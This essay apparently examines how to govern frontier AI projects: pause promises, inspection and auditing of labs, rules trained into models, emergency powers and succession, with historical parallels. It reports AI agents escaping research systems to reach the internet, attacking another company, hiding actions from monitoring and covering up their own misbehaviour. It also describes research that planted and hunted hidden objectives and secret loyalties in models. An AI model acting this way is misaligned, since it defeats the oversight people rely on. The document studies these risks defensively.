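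A promise to pause if the rival also pauses removes the fear of falling behind, but a company that believes its rival has stopped can still gain $27.1 billion by secretly continuing. Anthropic's new condition is weaker still, because it allows the company to continue if a competitor has a comparable model. The leading American companies are so close in capability that several of them could usually point to such a competitor. If every company reserves the right to continue for that reason, none of them has to stop.

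### Four pauses in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless paused some of their work several times in 2026.

| Pause | What prompted it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August: part of its training | Its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July | Two weeks; the largest planned run waited until 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer: outside cyber tests and riskier kinds of training | Its models had broken into real organisations during tests | Several weeks for the training |
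| OpenAI, September: training of its most capable models | A research model got limited access to the internet | 11 days |
| Anthropic, from November: initial training of its next model | A wish to strengthen security and safety work first | At least six weeks |

The companies announced all four as their own decisions. OpenAI's September pause is the best documented. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

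OpenAI itself decided when its systems were safe enough to resume training, and it told the public on 23 October, more than three weeks after it had resumed. On 22 October, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had reported further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One of these weaknesses could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

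These pauses show that a company can stop despite competition. They also required fairly little sacrifice. Eleven days is about an eighth of a three-month lead, and the September pause covered training and internal use, so OpenAI could keep selling its existing models. Three of the four followed incidents in which the company's own AI had got out of control, which threatened its reputation and exposed it to lawsuits. A company has a selfish reason to fix that kind of problem. It has much less reason to pause for a year to protect the public from a danger that its rivals are also creating.

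Anthropic's pause in November is the best counterexample, because the company gave up more and no particular incident forced it to. But no promise required Dario Amodei to announce the pause, and he could have decided against it.

### Which tools bind

| Tool | Who can enforce it | Record so far |
|---|---|---|
| Public benefit status | Shareholders with a large enough stake | No court guidance on how to balance |
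| Non-profit control | State attorneys general | Survived an attempt to end it in 2025 |
| Profit cap | The non-profit and the attorneys general | Removed in 2025 at an investor's request |
| Windfall commitment | Nobody, unless a contract names who can sue | Untested |
| Shares for outsiders | The shareholders, if their shares carry votes | Founders usually keep most of the votes |
| Promise to pause | Nobody | Anthropic weakened its promise in February 2026 |

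Only non-profit control has clearly held against a company's wishes, and it held because public officials could refuse their consent. The cap was also a legal restriction, but it was dropped after an important investor objected and the officials allowed the change. The promise to pause was a statement of intent that Anthropic could revise on its own.

Companies could make such a promise binding by staking money on it. In the two-company example, each could deposit $30 billion with a third party and lose it if it trained a model during an agreed pause. Cheating would then leave a company with $88.3 billion, less than the $91.2 billion it would have by keeping the promise. The deposit has to be larger if cheating is hard to detect. With a 50 per cent chance of detection, it would have to exceed $54 billion, more than half of what each company is worth. A government might also have to approve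 the agreement, since competition law restricts deals between rivals to hold back products.

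## Inspecting the project and the loyalties of its AI systems

A penalty for secret training works only if someone is likely to notice the training. Many other rules in a charter have the same weakness, because directors, auditors and regulators mostly know only what the project shows them. A board can't block a particular use of a model if it never hears about that use, and it will struggle to dismiss a chief executive who controls the evidence against him.

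METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work. The reviewers took many of the company's answers on trust, and they acknowledged in October 2025 that their methods would not hold up against a developer who tried to game the review. There is no sign that Anthropic tried to, but a charter has to work even when the person answering the questions is dishonest.

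### What the inspectors need to see

| What to inspect | What it could reveal | How a leader might hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities of unreleased models | A system that could help someone seize power, months before the public hears of it | Testing it badly, or not at all |
| Logs of internal use | Requests that have nothing to do with the project's work | Deleting entries, or running a copy that keeps no log |
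| Allocation of computing power | A training run that nobody approved | Booking it under another name |
| Changes to the model specification and training data | A new rule, or an unwritten loyalty, that favours one person | Publishing one document and training on another |

The project has to test new models often. Hastings-Woodhouse compares how much "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) could grow before a company's safety framework called for new tests. As of September 2025, the threshold was a doubling at OpenAI, a fourfold increase at Anthropic and a sixfold increase at Google DeepMind. A 64-fold increase would therefore trigger six rounds of tests at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and two at DeepMind. She also wants staff to report a capability well before it reaches the level that would force a pause, so that the board has time to think.

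The results should reach several bodies at once. In CRITIC, the intelligence alert system she takes as a model, an automated network sent each message to all its recipients simultaneously, so no superior could hold it back. But only the National Security Agency could send one. An AI project should not give one body sole control over sending alerts, because that body could suppress a warning.

A log of internal use should record who used which model, what they asked for and which safeguards they had switched off. Nobody who appears in the log should be able to edit it, and an outside body should hold a copy. Inspectors can read a random sample of the requests. If a plotter makes 50 incriminating requests among millions of ordinary ones, a 1 per cent sample has about a 40 per cent chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), and a 5 per cent sample has a 92 per cent chance. Inspectors would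 still have to recognise the request as incriminating. Since only a few people could misuse the whole project, it would make sense to read every request from its top dozen executives and sample the rest.

Logs and the systems that monitor AI can also be attacked. A METR researcher spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, according to METR, and a similar exercise at OpenAI found more. METR now argues that companies should protect their logging tools as carefully as their most critical security systems, because AI agents have started to cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour.

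Accounts of computing power have to be very exact to be useful. If a project with a million chips could account for 98 per cent of their time, the equivalent of 20,000 chips would remain unexplained. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, those chips could do about 6 × 10²⁵ operations in ninety days, roughly three times the usual estimate for training GPT-4. Even with perfect accounts, inspectors would miss some things, because retraining an existing model to favour one person takes a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to build it.

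### Who inspects, and who can dismiss them

| Inspector | What it can usually see | Who pays | Who can end its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board safety committee | What managers report, unless the charter gives it more | The project | Whoever appoints the directors |
| Internal audit | Nearly everything | The project | The chief executive, unless the board hires the auditors |
| Outside auditor | What the contract lists | Usually the project | The project, by hiring another firm |
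| Embedded evaluator | At most, what an employee sees | Donors or the project | The project, by withdrawing access |
| Regulator | What the law lets it demand | Taxpayers | The government, and in the United States often the president |

Internal auditors see the most and are the easiest to silence. A charter can reduce this risk of silencing by letting only the board hire and dismiss them. The chief executive can't silence a regulator, but the president might be able to, and the president may be the person who needs watching. The project therefore needs at least one other outside inspector.

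The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, combines several of these inspectors. The one-page document is voluntary, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains. Each company promises to monitor its models, to have an internal team check the monitoring, and to bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator. An independent board committee receives reports from both the team and the outside reviewer and makes sure the problems get fixed. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the companies will meet to set standards, but the Accord names no common auditor or testing method.

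Sending the auditor's report to directors is an improvement because it gives them a source of information besides the chief executive. However, under the Accord's wording, as reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), auditors check whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. The dangers the Accord lists are cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems, and a model that obeyed only the chief executive could pass an audit on all of them.

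Governments can also do their own inspections. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent. The centre's experts first thought OpenAI's other defences made the flaws useless to an attacker, then found a way past those defences that worked about half the time. This shows that a government team can find flaws a leading company has missed, but the centre was working under a voluntary agreement that OpenAI could end.

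State law provides a firmer check, because a company could not cancel a required audit after an unwelcome result. Illinois's SB 315 will require annual audits from 2028, though federal law might displace such rules before then. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, discusses a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would override much state law. States can also sue after something has gone wrong. California did so in November 2026, alleging that 80 incidents at OpenAI showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

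### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic with the same access as employees, and Sam Altman quickly made the same pledge for OpenAI. Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". But on 5 October both companies were still asking for strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it only wanted to remove confidential information.

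Anthropic then conceded the main point. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that since 15 October, six METR employees have had desks, company computers and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can remove passages in narrowly defined categories. METR may publicly object to a removal without revealing the removed text. The evaluators can't see customer data, legally privileged material or, generally, the models' architecture. The architecture probably matters least for finding a hidden loyalty, which comes from training. Customer data matters more, because armies and ministries are customers, and an evaluator who can't see how they use Claude can't tell whether one of them is preparing to misuse power.

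OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI checking whether its models could secretly work against their developers. They may publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently, though they may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. METR will study one large training run, a narrower task than it had proposed. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. The evaluators have no access to the company's internal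 chat, and none will check whether OpenAI follows its safety rules.

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three staff that autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, Balesni says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak, which could keep evaluators from learning about concerns and publishing them.

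Still, the terms have improved a lot in a few years. METR had no right to share findings from its early work on GPT-4 and Claude outside the companies, and in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* it asked people not to call that work an audit. In October 2025 it published a review of OpenAI's tests of an open model, with 17 recommendations, though OpenAI had to approve the text (METR, 2025). For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. Four rivals gave the same outsider this access within a month, which undermines the claim that competition makes such access impossible.

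All this access depends on the companies' continued consent. Anthropic's safety policy guarantees much less. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that an outside party must review a risk report only if the model passes a very high capability threshold and Anthropic itself considers the report significantly redacted. A company could avoid the review by deciding that its redactions were minor.

### Who pays the auditor

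The best experimental evidence about auditors comes from Gujarat, a state in western India that made polluting factories hire and pay their own environmental auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes a two-year trial of a different system in 473 factories. The researchers randomly chose about half of the factories, assigned them auditors by lottery, and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers then repeated some of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

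Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories broke the legal limit for particles in their smoke. The repeat measurements put the true figure at 59 per cent. Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories they inspected cut their pollution. The trial shows that auditors in the same place reported very different facts once the factories no longer chose and paid them. It changed several things together, so it can't show how much each one contributed.

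Richer markets have had the same problem. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) examines a period in the 1970s when Moody's charged bond issuers while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. Standard & Poor's rated the same bonds lower on average, but the difference disappeared after it began charging issuers too.

Anthropic seems to understand the problem. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company says its evaluators should own no shares in it and not depend on it financially. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't have to please any one company to survive. Other organizations are more exposed to financial pressure from AI companies. For example, thezvi relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire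 declined.

Access can influence evaluators as much as money can. Anthropic requires the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio to get approval before publishing its review, and will consider giving it wider access and publication rights afterwards. This gives SecureBio an incentive to be agreeable during the review on which its future access depends, though there may be good reasons to be cautious with a new partner at first.

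Gujarat's system would be fairly easy to adapt. Every large AI project could pay 0.1 per cent of its revenue into a fund controlled by an independent body. Based on its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic alone would contribute about $67 million a year. The body would choose each project's auditors, by lottery if there were enough qualified ones, and the project could object to an auditor only because of a specific conflict of interest.

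Repeat measurements are harder to apply to AI systems, because no instrument measures loyalty the way one measures smoke. The body could instead give auditors a mix of ordinary models and models in which researchers had planted a hidden loyalty, and pay more to the teams that told them apart. It would then know how reliable an auditor's assurance was.

### Rules placed in the AI itself

Inspectors can check only a sample of what happens in a project, whereas a rule trained into an AI system applies to every request. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train their systems to follow the law and to refuse to help with a coup. They also recommend that systems that do AI research refuse to help anyone get around security or plant a secret loyalty. They want developers to put these rules into government contracts as well as model specifications.

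Their scenarios show why a simple rule to obey the law is not enough. In one, a company trains its AI engineers to follow any legal instruction, after managers argue that further ethical limits would reduce productivity. Planting a secret loyalty in the next model may be legal, so the AI engineers do it when told to. In another, an army buys robots that must obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody has settled which comes first. The rule therefore has to name some forbidden acts and state whose instructions take priority in a conflict.

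In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues warn of "AI henchmen", agents that would break the law for whoever they served. They argue that the law should impose duties on AI agents directly, without necessarily giving them rights. A human official who carries out an illegal order risks prison, but an AI system does not, so its designers have to build it to refuse such orders. O'Keefe and colleagues think this matters most for systems that exercise state power.

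The law is often unclear when it matters most. In 2026 two American courts reached opposite conclusions about the government's designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. An AI system that had to act on such a dispute before the courts ruled could not have known which judges would prevail. A leader who controls the legislature can also legalize a seizure of power before attempting it.

Anthropic tries to address this by appealing to legitimacy as well as law. In the constitution for Claude it published in January 2026, it asks Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that people seizing power have historically needed. Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. To judge legitimacy, it should consider whether people are gaining power fairly, whether courts or elections can still check them, and whether they are acting openly. Helping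 anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society is one of a few things Claude must never do, whatever the argument.

OpenAI takes a different approach in its Model Spec. In the late 2025 version, it promises not to let people use its models for mass surveillance or in ways that would erode people's participation in civic life. The most basic rules take precedence over anything a customer asks. OpenAI also tells its models not to enforce the law, for example by reporting people on their own initiative. That limit seems sensible, because a system that can refuse but not intervene does less damage when it misunderstands the situation.

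Anthropic's approach depends more on the model's judgement, and a model could wrongly refuse a lawful government or accept a clever excuse from an unlawful one. OpenAI's approach depends more on the company's own promise, which is the weaker protection if the danger is the company's leader.

Both companies can rewrite their own documents. Customers and journalists would notice a change to the published text, but they might not find out if a model followed different rules. Anthropic's constitution covers only Claude's mainstream, generally available versions, and the company says that some specialised models don't fully fit it. The system a plotter needs could be an internal research model or one built for an army. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin, quoted by thezvi, complains that the compliance framework Anthropic adopted alongside its safety policy contains no binding provisions on internal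 use.

Outsiders can ask the public version of Claude to help plan a coup and see whether it refuses. To check an internal version, they need to run the same tests on it and compare its training data with the published rules. They also need to know that the model they tested is the one in use. An inspector can compute a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one of the model's weights. The project's computers could then run only models whose fingerprints are on the inspector's list. This would prevent anyone from swapping in another model after the inspection, but it wouldn't show that the inspected model is loyal to the right people.

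### Finding a secret loyalty

Ordinary tests would probably miss a secret loyalty, so researchers have practised by planting hidden aims in models and asking others to find them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit mistakes in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong. Three had access to the weights and training data and found the hidden aim, but the fourth, which could only ask the model questions, did not.

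This is a strong argument for deep access, though the experiment was small, with four teams and one model. *AuditBench* (2026) is broader, using AI agents to investigate 56 models built with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret loyalty to a country. The agents' success varied greatly with how the researchers had planted the behaviour, and the behaviour was harder to find in models trained not to confess. Some tools that did well in separate tests gave the agents little help.

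Auditors can find some hidden loyalties, but a clean result is weak evidence that a skilled plotter hasn't hidden one. He would have the project's best researchers or AI systems, and he could test his model against every published detection method before anyone inspected it. Auditors should therefore keep some of their methods secret from the project. They should also examine how the project made the model. If the project keeps a permanent record of all training data and code, and two people with different superiors approve each change, a plotter has to deceive someone or leave a gap in the record.

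As ITPro and thezvi describe the four assessments, none specifically looks for a model that works for one person inside the company. At OpenAI, Apollo will look for models that work against their developers' intentions. Many of the same methods would apply to both problems, so checking for this one as well should take little extra work.

### Secrecy, security and cost

AI companies have understandable reasons to limit what inspectors publish. METR's report of 5 November found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic removed a great deal from the report. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what caused the acceleration would show others how to go faster and so increase the risks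 that METR worries about.

That argument is a good reason to keep some facts from the public, but not from the inspectors. A few cleared inspectors could read the full version and state whether the withheld parts would change the conclusion, as METR did for the four companies in early 2026. Without that statement, readers can't tell whether something was withheld to protect a trade secret or to avoid embarrassment. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки* reports that OpenAI's edits to the outside report on its agents' attack on Hugging Face changed the structure, tone and emphasis, though the researchers said that their main conclusions survived. More than 200 researchers have since signed a letter calling for fully independent assessments and protection for the people who carry them out.

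Reuters reports that one precaution under discussion is to have company staff watch the embedded evaluators as they work. This would do more harm than good, because an employee would be unlikely to describe a chief executive's misconduct in front of the executive's representative. Barring evaluators from working at two companies at the same time would be less harmful, although it would use up scarce experts faster.

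Inspectors can also create security risks. METR disclosed two incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. OpenAI (2026) reported that during tests by two outside partners, its models had acted beyond the limits of the test. Both risks are smaller if inspectors work on the project's premises, on its computers, and never take weights away, as METR's team does at Anthropic. But a dishonest project could then control what appears on their screens, so inspectors should be able to choose records at random, question the engineers who keep them and visit the data centres without warning.

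Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, or nearly 900 for each of the six METR evaluators. Cost is the weakest objection to a larger team, since a hundred inspectors at $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, about 0.15 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue in late 2026. It would be much harder to find a hundred people who understand frontier AI and don't already work for a company that builds it.

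## Emergency powers, amendment and succession

Boards and inspectors usually need days or weeks to reach a decision, but an AI project will sometimes have only hours. In the earlier example, thieves attack hospitals with a stolen model while the defensive model awaits approval. The project's rules will also go out of date, because nobody can foresee what AI will be able to do in five years. A charter therefore has to let someone act quickly and let someone change the rules. A leader could use either power to escape every other restriction, by declaring an emergency that never ends or by amending the clauses that limit him.

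### The Roman dictator and the German president

In a crisis, the Roman Republic gave one man nearly all the powers of the state, and for about three centuries it got them back every time. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004), a law professor's article on responses to terrorism, explains how the office worked. The Senate could ask the two consuls, Rome's ordinary chief executives, to appoint a dictator, but the consul who made the appointment could not choose himself. He would lose power to whomever he chose, so he had good reason to refuse unless the danger was real. The dictator was appointed for a particular task, such as fighting off an invasion, and needed the Senate's consent to spend money. He served for at most six months and could not renew his term. About ninety men held the office, and Ackerman writes that none of them broke the time limit.

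Some historians doubt that six months was ever a formal limit, and Roman authors wrote about the earliest dictators centuries later, so this account may be too neat. The office fell out of use after 202 BC. Sulla revived it in 82 BC, after taking Rome with soldiers personally loyal to him, and a new law gave him power, with no fixed end date, to rewrite the constitution. Julius Caesar later obtained a ten-year dictatorship, then one for life. Both men escaped the old limits through new legislation, which is a reason to forbid changes to the charter during an emergency. But such a clause would not have stopped Sulla's army, and it would not stop a leader whose AI systems already obeyed only him.

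Germany's Weimar constitution of 1919 had much weaker limits. Article 48 let the president decide for himself that public order was in danger, then use the army and suspend seven basic rights. The chancellor or a minister had to countersign his decrees, but the president could appoint and dismiss the chancellor. A decree stayed in force unless a majority of the Reichstag, the parliament, voted to cancel it.

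In July 1930 the Reichstag rejected the government's financial reforms. President Paul von Hindenburg imposed them by decree, and the Reichstag cancelled the decree by 236 votes to 221. Hindenburg then dissolved the Reichstag and reissued the measures. Over the next two years, decrees largely replaced legislation.

| Year | Laws the Reichstag passed | Decrees under Article 48 |
|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 98 | 5 |
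| 1931 | 34 | 44 |
| 1932 | 5 | 60 |

The Reichstag building burned on 27 February 1933, four weeks after Adolf Hitler became chancellor. The next day Hindenburg signed a decree suspending all seven rights, and the police used it to arrest the Nazis' opponents. The decree had no end date and stayed in force until 1945. On 23 March, with the Communist deputies in custody or in hiding, the Reichstag voted to let Hitler's cabinet make laws on its own, with the two-thirds majority the constitution required.

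### Making emergencies end by default

A charter that avoids Weimar's mistakes does not let the person who gains emergency powers declare the emergency. The powers end on a set date unless other people vote to extend them, and the leader cannot dismiss those people in the meantime. This last protection appears in France's 1958 constitution, which lets the president rule by decree in a crisis but bars him from dissolving the National Assembly while he does so.

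A fixed end date achieves little if renewal is easy. Ackerman noted in 2004 that Israel had been under an official state of emergency since its creation. Each declaration lasted at most a year, but a simple majority could renew it indefinitely. Ackerman proposes raising the majority needed for renewal in steps. A government could act alone for a week or two. A simple majority of the legislature could then continue the emergency for two or three months, 60 per cent for another two, and 70 per cent for two more. Every extension after that would need 80 per cent. If the emergency lapsed, the threshold would come down only gradually, so the government could not reset it by declaring a new emergency.

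The table applies his percentages to the earlier board of seven. Each independent director again has a 0.1 probability of backing a needless extension and a 0.7 probability of recognising a needed one. The leader's followers always support him.

| Threshold | Votes needed | Needless extension passes, three followers | Needless extension passes, four followers | Needed extension passes, no followers |
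|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 4 | 34% | 100% | 87% |
| 60 or 70 per cent | 5 | 5% | 27% | 65% |
| 80 per cent | 6 | 0.4% | 3% | 33% |

A leader with four followers can always get the first extension but will struggle to get a third or fourth. At the highest threshold, however, a needed extension fails two thirds of the time. The harm is limited because the project can still act under its ordinary rules. If deploying a model normally takes five votes, five directors can approve the defensive model for the hospitals and still refuse to extend the leader's special powers.

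Ackerman wrote in The American Prospect that he was not committed to the exact numbers, and an AI project should change them. He was designing for legislatures, which take days to assemble. Seven directors can meet by phone, so nobody should need sole authority for more than about 48 hours. Two months between renewals is also a long time in a field where OpenAI's pause of September 2026 lasted 11 days, so renewal every two weeks would be more suitable.

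Ackerman would not copy Rome's practice of replacing the leader in an emergency, since it would be odd to remove an experienced prime minister when the danger was greatest. An AI project could copy part of it by letting two members of the safety board declare an emergency and giving the emergency powers to the head of security. The chief executive would then lose authority in an emergency, so he would have no reason to invent one.

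The charter should also limit emergency powers to what the task requires. Whoever runs the defence of the hospitals needs to release one model to them quickly, but does not need to release the weights, rewrite the model specification, dismiss an overseer or switch off the logs. The charter can forbid all four during an emergency. His access can depend on digital credentials that stop working on the expiry date, provided that the people who issue them do not report to him.

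If each extension of emergency powers requires a larger majority, a leader has a stronger motive to hide his mistakes, because he needs the votes of people who don't trust him. Ackerman would therefore give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee an emergency. The opposition would offer three candidates to chair each committee, and the legislative majority would pick the one it found least objectionable. In an AI project, the directors who voted against the emergency could choose the inspectors.

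### What governments do with emergency clauses

Evidence from national constitutions suggests that leaving emergency powers out of the charter as a precaution would not prevent states of emergency. At least 137 countries declared one or more between 1985 and 2014, and countries without an emergency clause in their constitutions declared them more often (Bjørnskov and Voigt, *Why do governments call a state of emergency?*, 2018). This doesn't prove that the missing clause was the cause, but it suggests that governments without a procedure improvise one.

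Governments that could declare an emergency more easily did so more often after natural disasters, but not more often in response to political turmoil. Strict rules on declaration may therefore discourage governments from declaring emergencies for convenience, while doing little to stop a leader who is fighting for power. That makes it more important to limit what a leader can do after the declaration.

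Governments also break their own rules on emergency powers. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) examined 853 emergency declarations and classed 115, or 13 per cent, as unlawful. Autocratic governments were more likely to break the rules than democratic ones. Declarations were also more often unconstitutional in countries that required a second chamber of parliament to approve them. This may be because governments skip votes they expect to lose, and because each extra requirement is another they can break.

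The pandemic reversed part of this pattern. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that unlawful emergencies were then substantially more likely in democracies, and that a better rule of law went with a higher risk. So a project shouldn't assume that leaders who have always followed its rules will follow them in a crisis. More permissive emergency clauses also raised the risk of unlawful behaviour, which weakens the argument that leaders would obey rules that gave them more freedom.

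Democracies were 75 per cent more likely to erode while under a state of emergency, according to *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), which covers sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016. Some of that difference probably comes from the crises themselves, since a war or an economic collapse can damage a democracy even without a declared emergency.

### Rules that are too easy or too hard to change

Many constitutions forbid amendments during an emergency. Albert and Roznai's *Emergency Unamendability* illustrates the reason with the September 11 attacks, after which President George W. Bush's approval reached 90 per cent. He could probably have passed an amendment weakening the rights of terrorism suspects, even though the US constitution is extremely hard to amend. However, a crisis may also reveal a fault in the rules that people need to fix at once. The ban still seems right for an AI project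 if emergencies last only weeks, because the amendment can wait until the emergency is over.

Outside emergencies, the amendment rule limits how strong all the other rules can be. If releasing the weights takes six votes out of seven but amending the charter takes only five, five directors can lower the release threshold to five and then release the weights. Amending a rule should therefore take at least as many votes as the rule itself requires.

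An amendment to a voting rule should also need at least as many votes as the new rule would require. Otherwise four directors on a board of seven who admire the chief executive could raise the number of votes needed to dismiss him from four to seven, and their successors could dismiss him only by a unanimous vote. A minority with the power to stop something should also be able to block the repeal of that power. If any three of the seven directors can order a pause, repealing that power should take at least five votes.

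Entrenchment makes a rule harder to change than ordinary rules, which can preserve a mistake as easily as a safeguard. If MacAskill's draft treaty had permanently fixed the size of training run that needs the project's approval, better algorithms might eventually have let someone build a dangerous model below the limit.

*The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, by Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, finds that national constitutions have lasted an average of only 17 years since 1789. Elkins and colleagues treat executive ambition as a principal threat, and find that wars and other crises also destabilise constitutions. Constitutions seem to last longer when many people take part in adopting them, when they are written in specific terms and when they are fairly easy to amend.

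Making a constitution easier to amend may help it last, because people who can't amend a constitution may replace it. The Comparative Constitutions Project's *Norway's Enduring Constitution* reports that constitutions last longer where the threshold for amendment is relatively low. It reports the same where courts can review laws, because judges can adapt the text by reinterpreting it. The United States constitution is an exception to the pattern on amendment. It has lasted since 1789, yet *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* observes that reformers have proposed thousands of amendments in the past half century without success.

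These findings concern countries, and a constitution that lasts is not necessarily a good one, since a tyrant could keep one in force for decades. But an AI project has even more reason than a country to expect that its rules will need to change, and its leaders could escape a rigid charter by moving the staff and computers to a new company. OpenAI's staff, for example, nearly left for Microsoft in five days.

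A sensible charter would entrench only a few clauses that should rarely need to change, such as the project's purpose, the appointment rules and the ban on loyalty to one person. The charter could require the board to approve any amendment to these clauses twice, a year apart. If one of the board's seven seats went to a new member every year, the second vote would include someone who had not voted the first time. The delay would also give outsiders time to object, as former OpenAI employees did to the company's 2024 plan to end its non-profit's control. The board could revise technical matters, such as the list of tests for a new model, with an ordinary vote.

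A sunset clause, which ends a provision on a set date unless someone renews it, is a good way to limit powers but is dangerous when applied to safeguards. If the rule requiring outside audits expired every three years, a leader who disliked auditors could end the audits just by blocking its renewal.

### Intelsat's temporary treaty

Founders who can't yet agree on permanent rules can adopt temporary ones. The United States and its partners did this when they created Intelsat, the satellite organisation on which MacAskill modelled his coalition. Their interim agreement of August 1964 made an American company, Comsat, the manager of the system. Comsat began with about 61 per cent of the votes and a guarantee that it would keep more than half. The other countries, few of which could contribute much technology, accepted American control in exchange for a commitment to negotiate new terms, with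 1 January 1970 as the target date.

The negotiations took longer than planned, and the permanent agreement came into force only in February 1973. The interim agreement stayed in force until then, so the satellites kept working. The partners had gained a lot by accepting poor terms for nine years. Under the permanent agreement, no member could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes on the board of governors, and every state had one vote in a separate assembly. Comsat later handed management to Intelsat's own staff.

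MacAskill's draft treaty, published by Forethought, copies this approach because he wants to avoid settling major decisions too early. All its terms are interim. The members must agree on permanent ones within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first.

The approach may not transfer well to AGI. Intelsat's partners became stronger during the interim period, as more countries joined and Europe developed its own space industry. With AGI, the country that controls most of the project could become much stronger than its partners, who would then have to negotiate when they had the least bargaining power. Five years is also long enough for an AI-enabled coup. An expert committee would decide, if necessary, when the project had reached AGI, but the draft does not specify who appoints the committee. If the United States had most of the votes, it might be able to delay the decision.

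The draft also has no rule for a missed deadline. If the interim terms simply continue, the United States has no reason to negotiate. If they expire, the partners lose their protection while half the computers remain in the United States. It would be safer to settle the permanent terms before AGI and to ensure that the strongest member loses something by delaying. For example, the treaty could forbid new training runs after the deadline until the members agreed, while letting existing models keep running.

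### Who holds the weights afterwards

A leader's promise may count for little after someone else takes over, as Britain found with the Manhattan Project. In September 1944 President Roosevelt agreed with Winston Churchill that their countries would continue to collaborate on atomic energy after the war. Roosevelt died seven months later. In 1946 Congress, where hardly anyone knew of the agreement, passed a law that cut Britain off from American nuclear secrets.

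An AI project will outlast some of its leaders and may be bought, seized or closed. If its charter doesn't cover these events, the outcome will depend on who has access to its systems at the time. The table gives a reasonable starting point for these provisions.

| Event | Model weights | Computing power | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | A deputy named in advance takes over the key | The project keeps it | Heirs get the shares without any extra votes |
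| Departure | The project changes the keys the same day | The leader's access ends the same day | Any extra votes lapse |
| Merger | The buyer gets them only if it accepts the charter | The buyer gets it on the same condition | The board approves the merger by its highest threshold |
| Nationalisation | Independent keyholders keep their parts of the key | The state takes what is on its territory | A statute keeps independent overseers in place |
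| Dissolution | A custodian stores or destroys them | Creditors get the chips after the project has erased the weights | The custodian's board decides what happens to the models |

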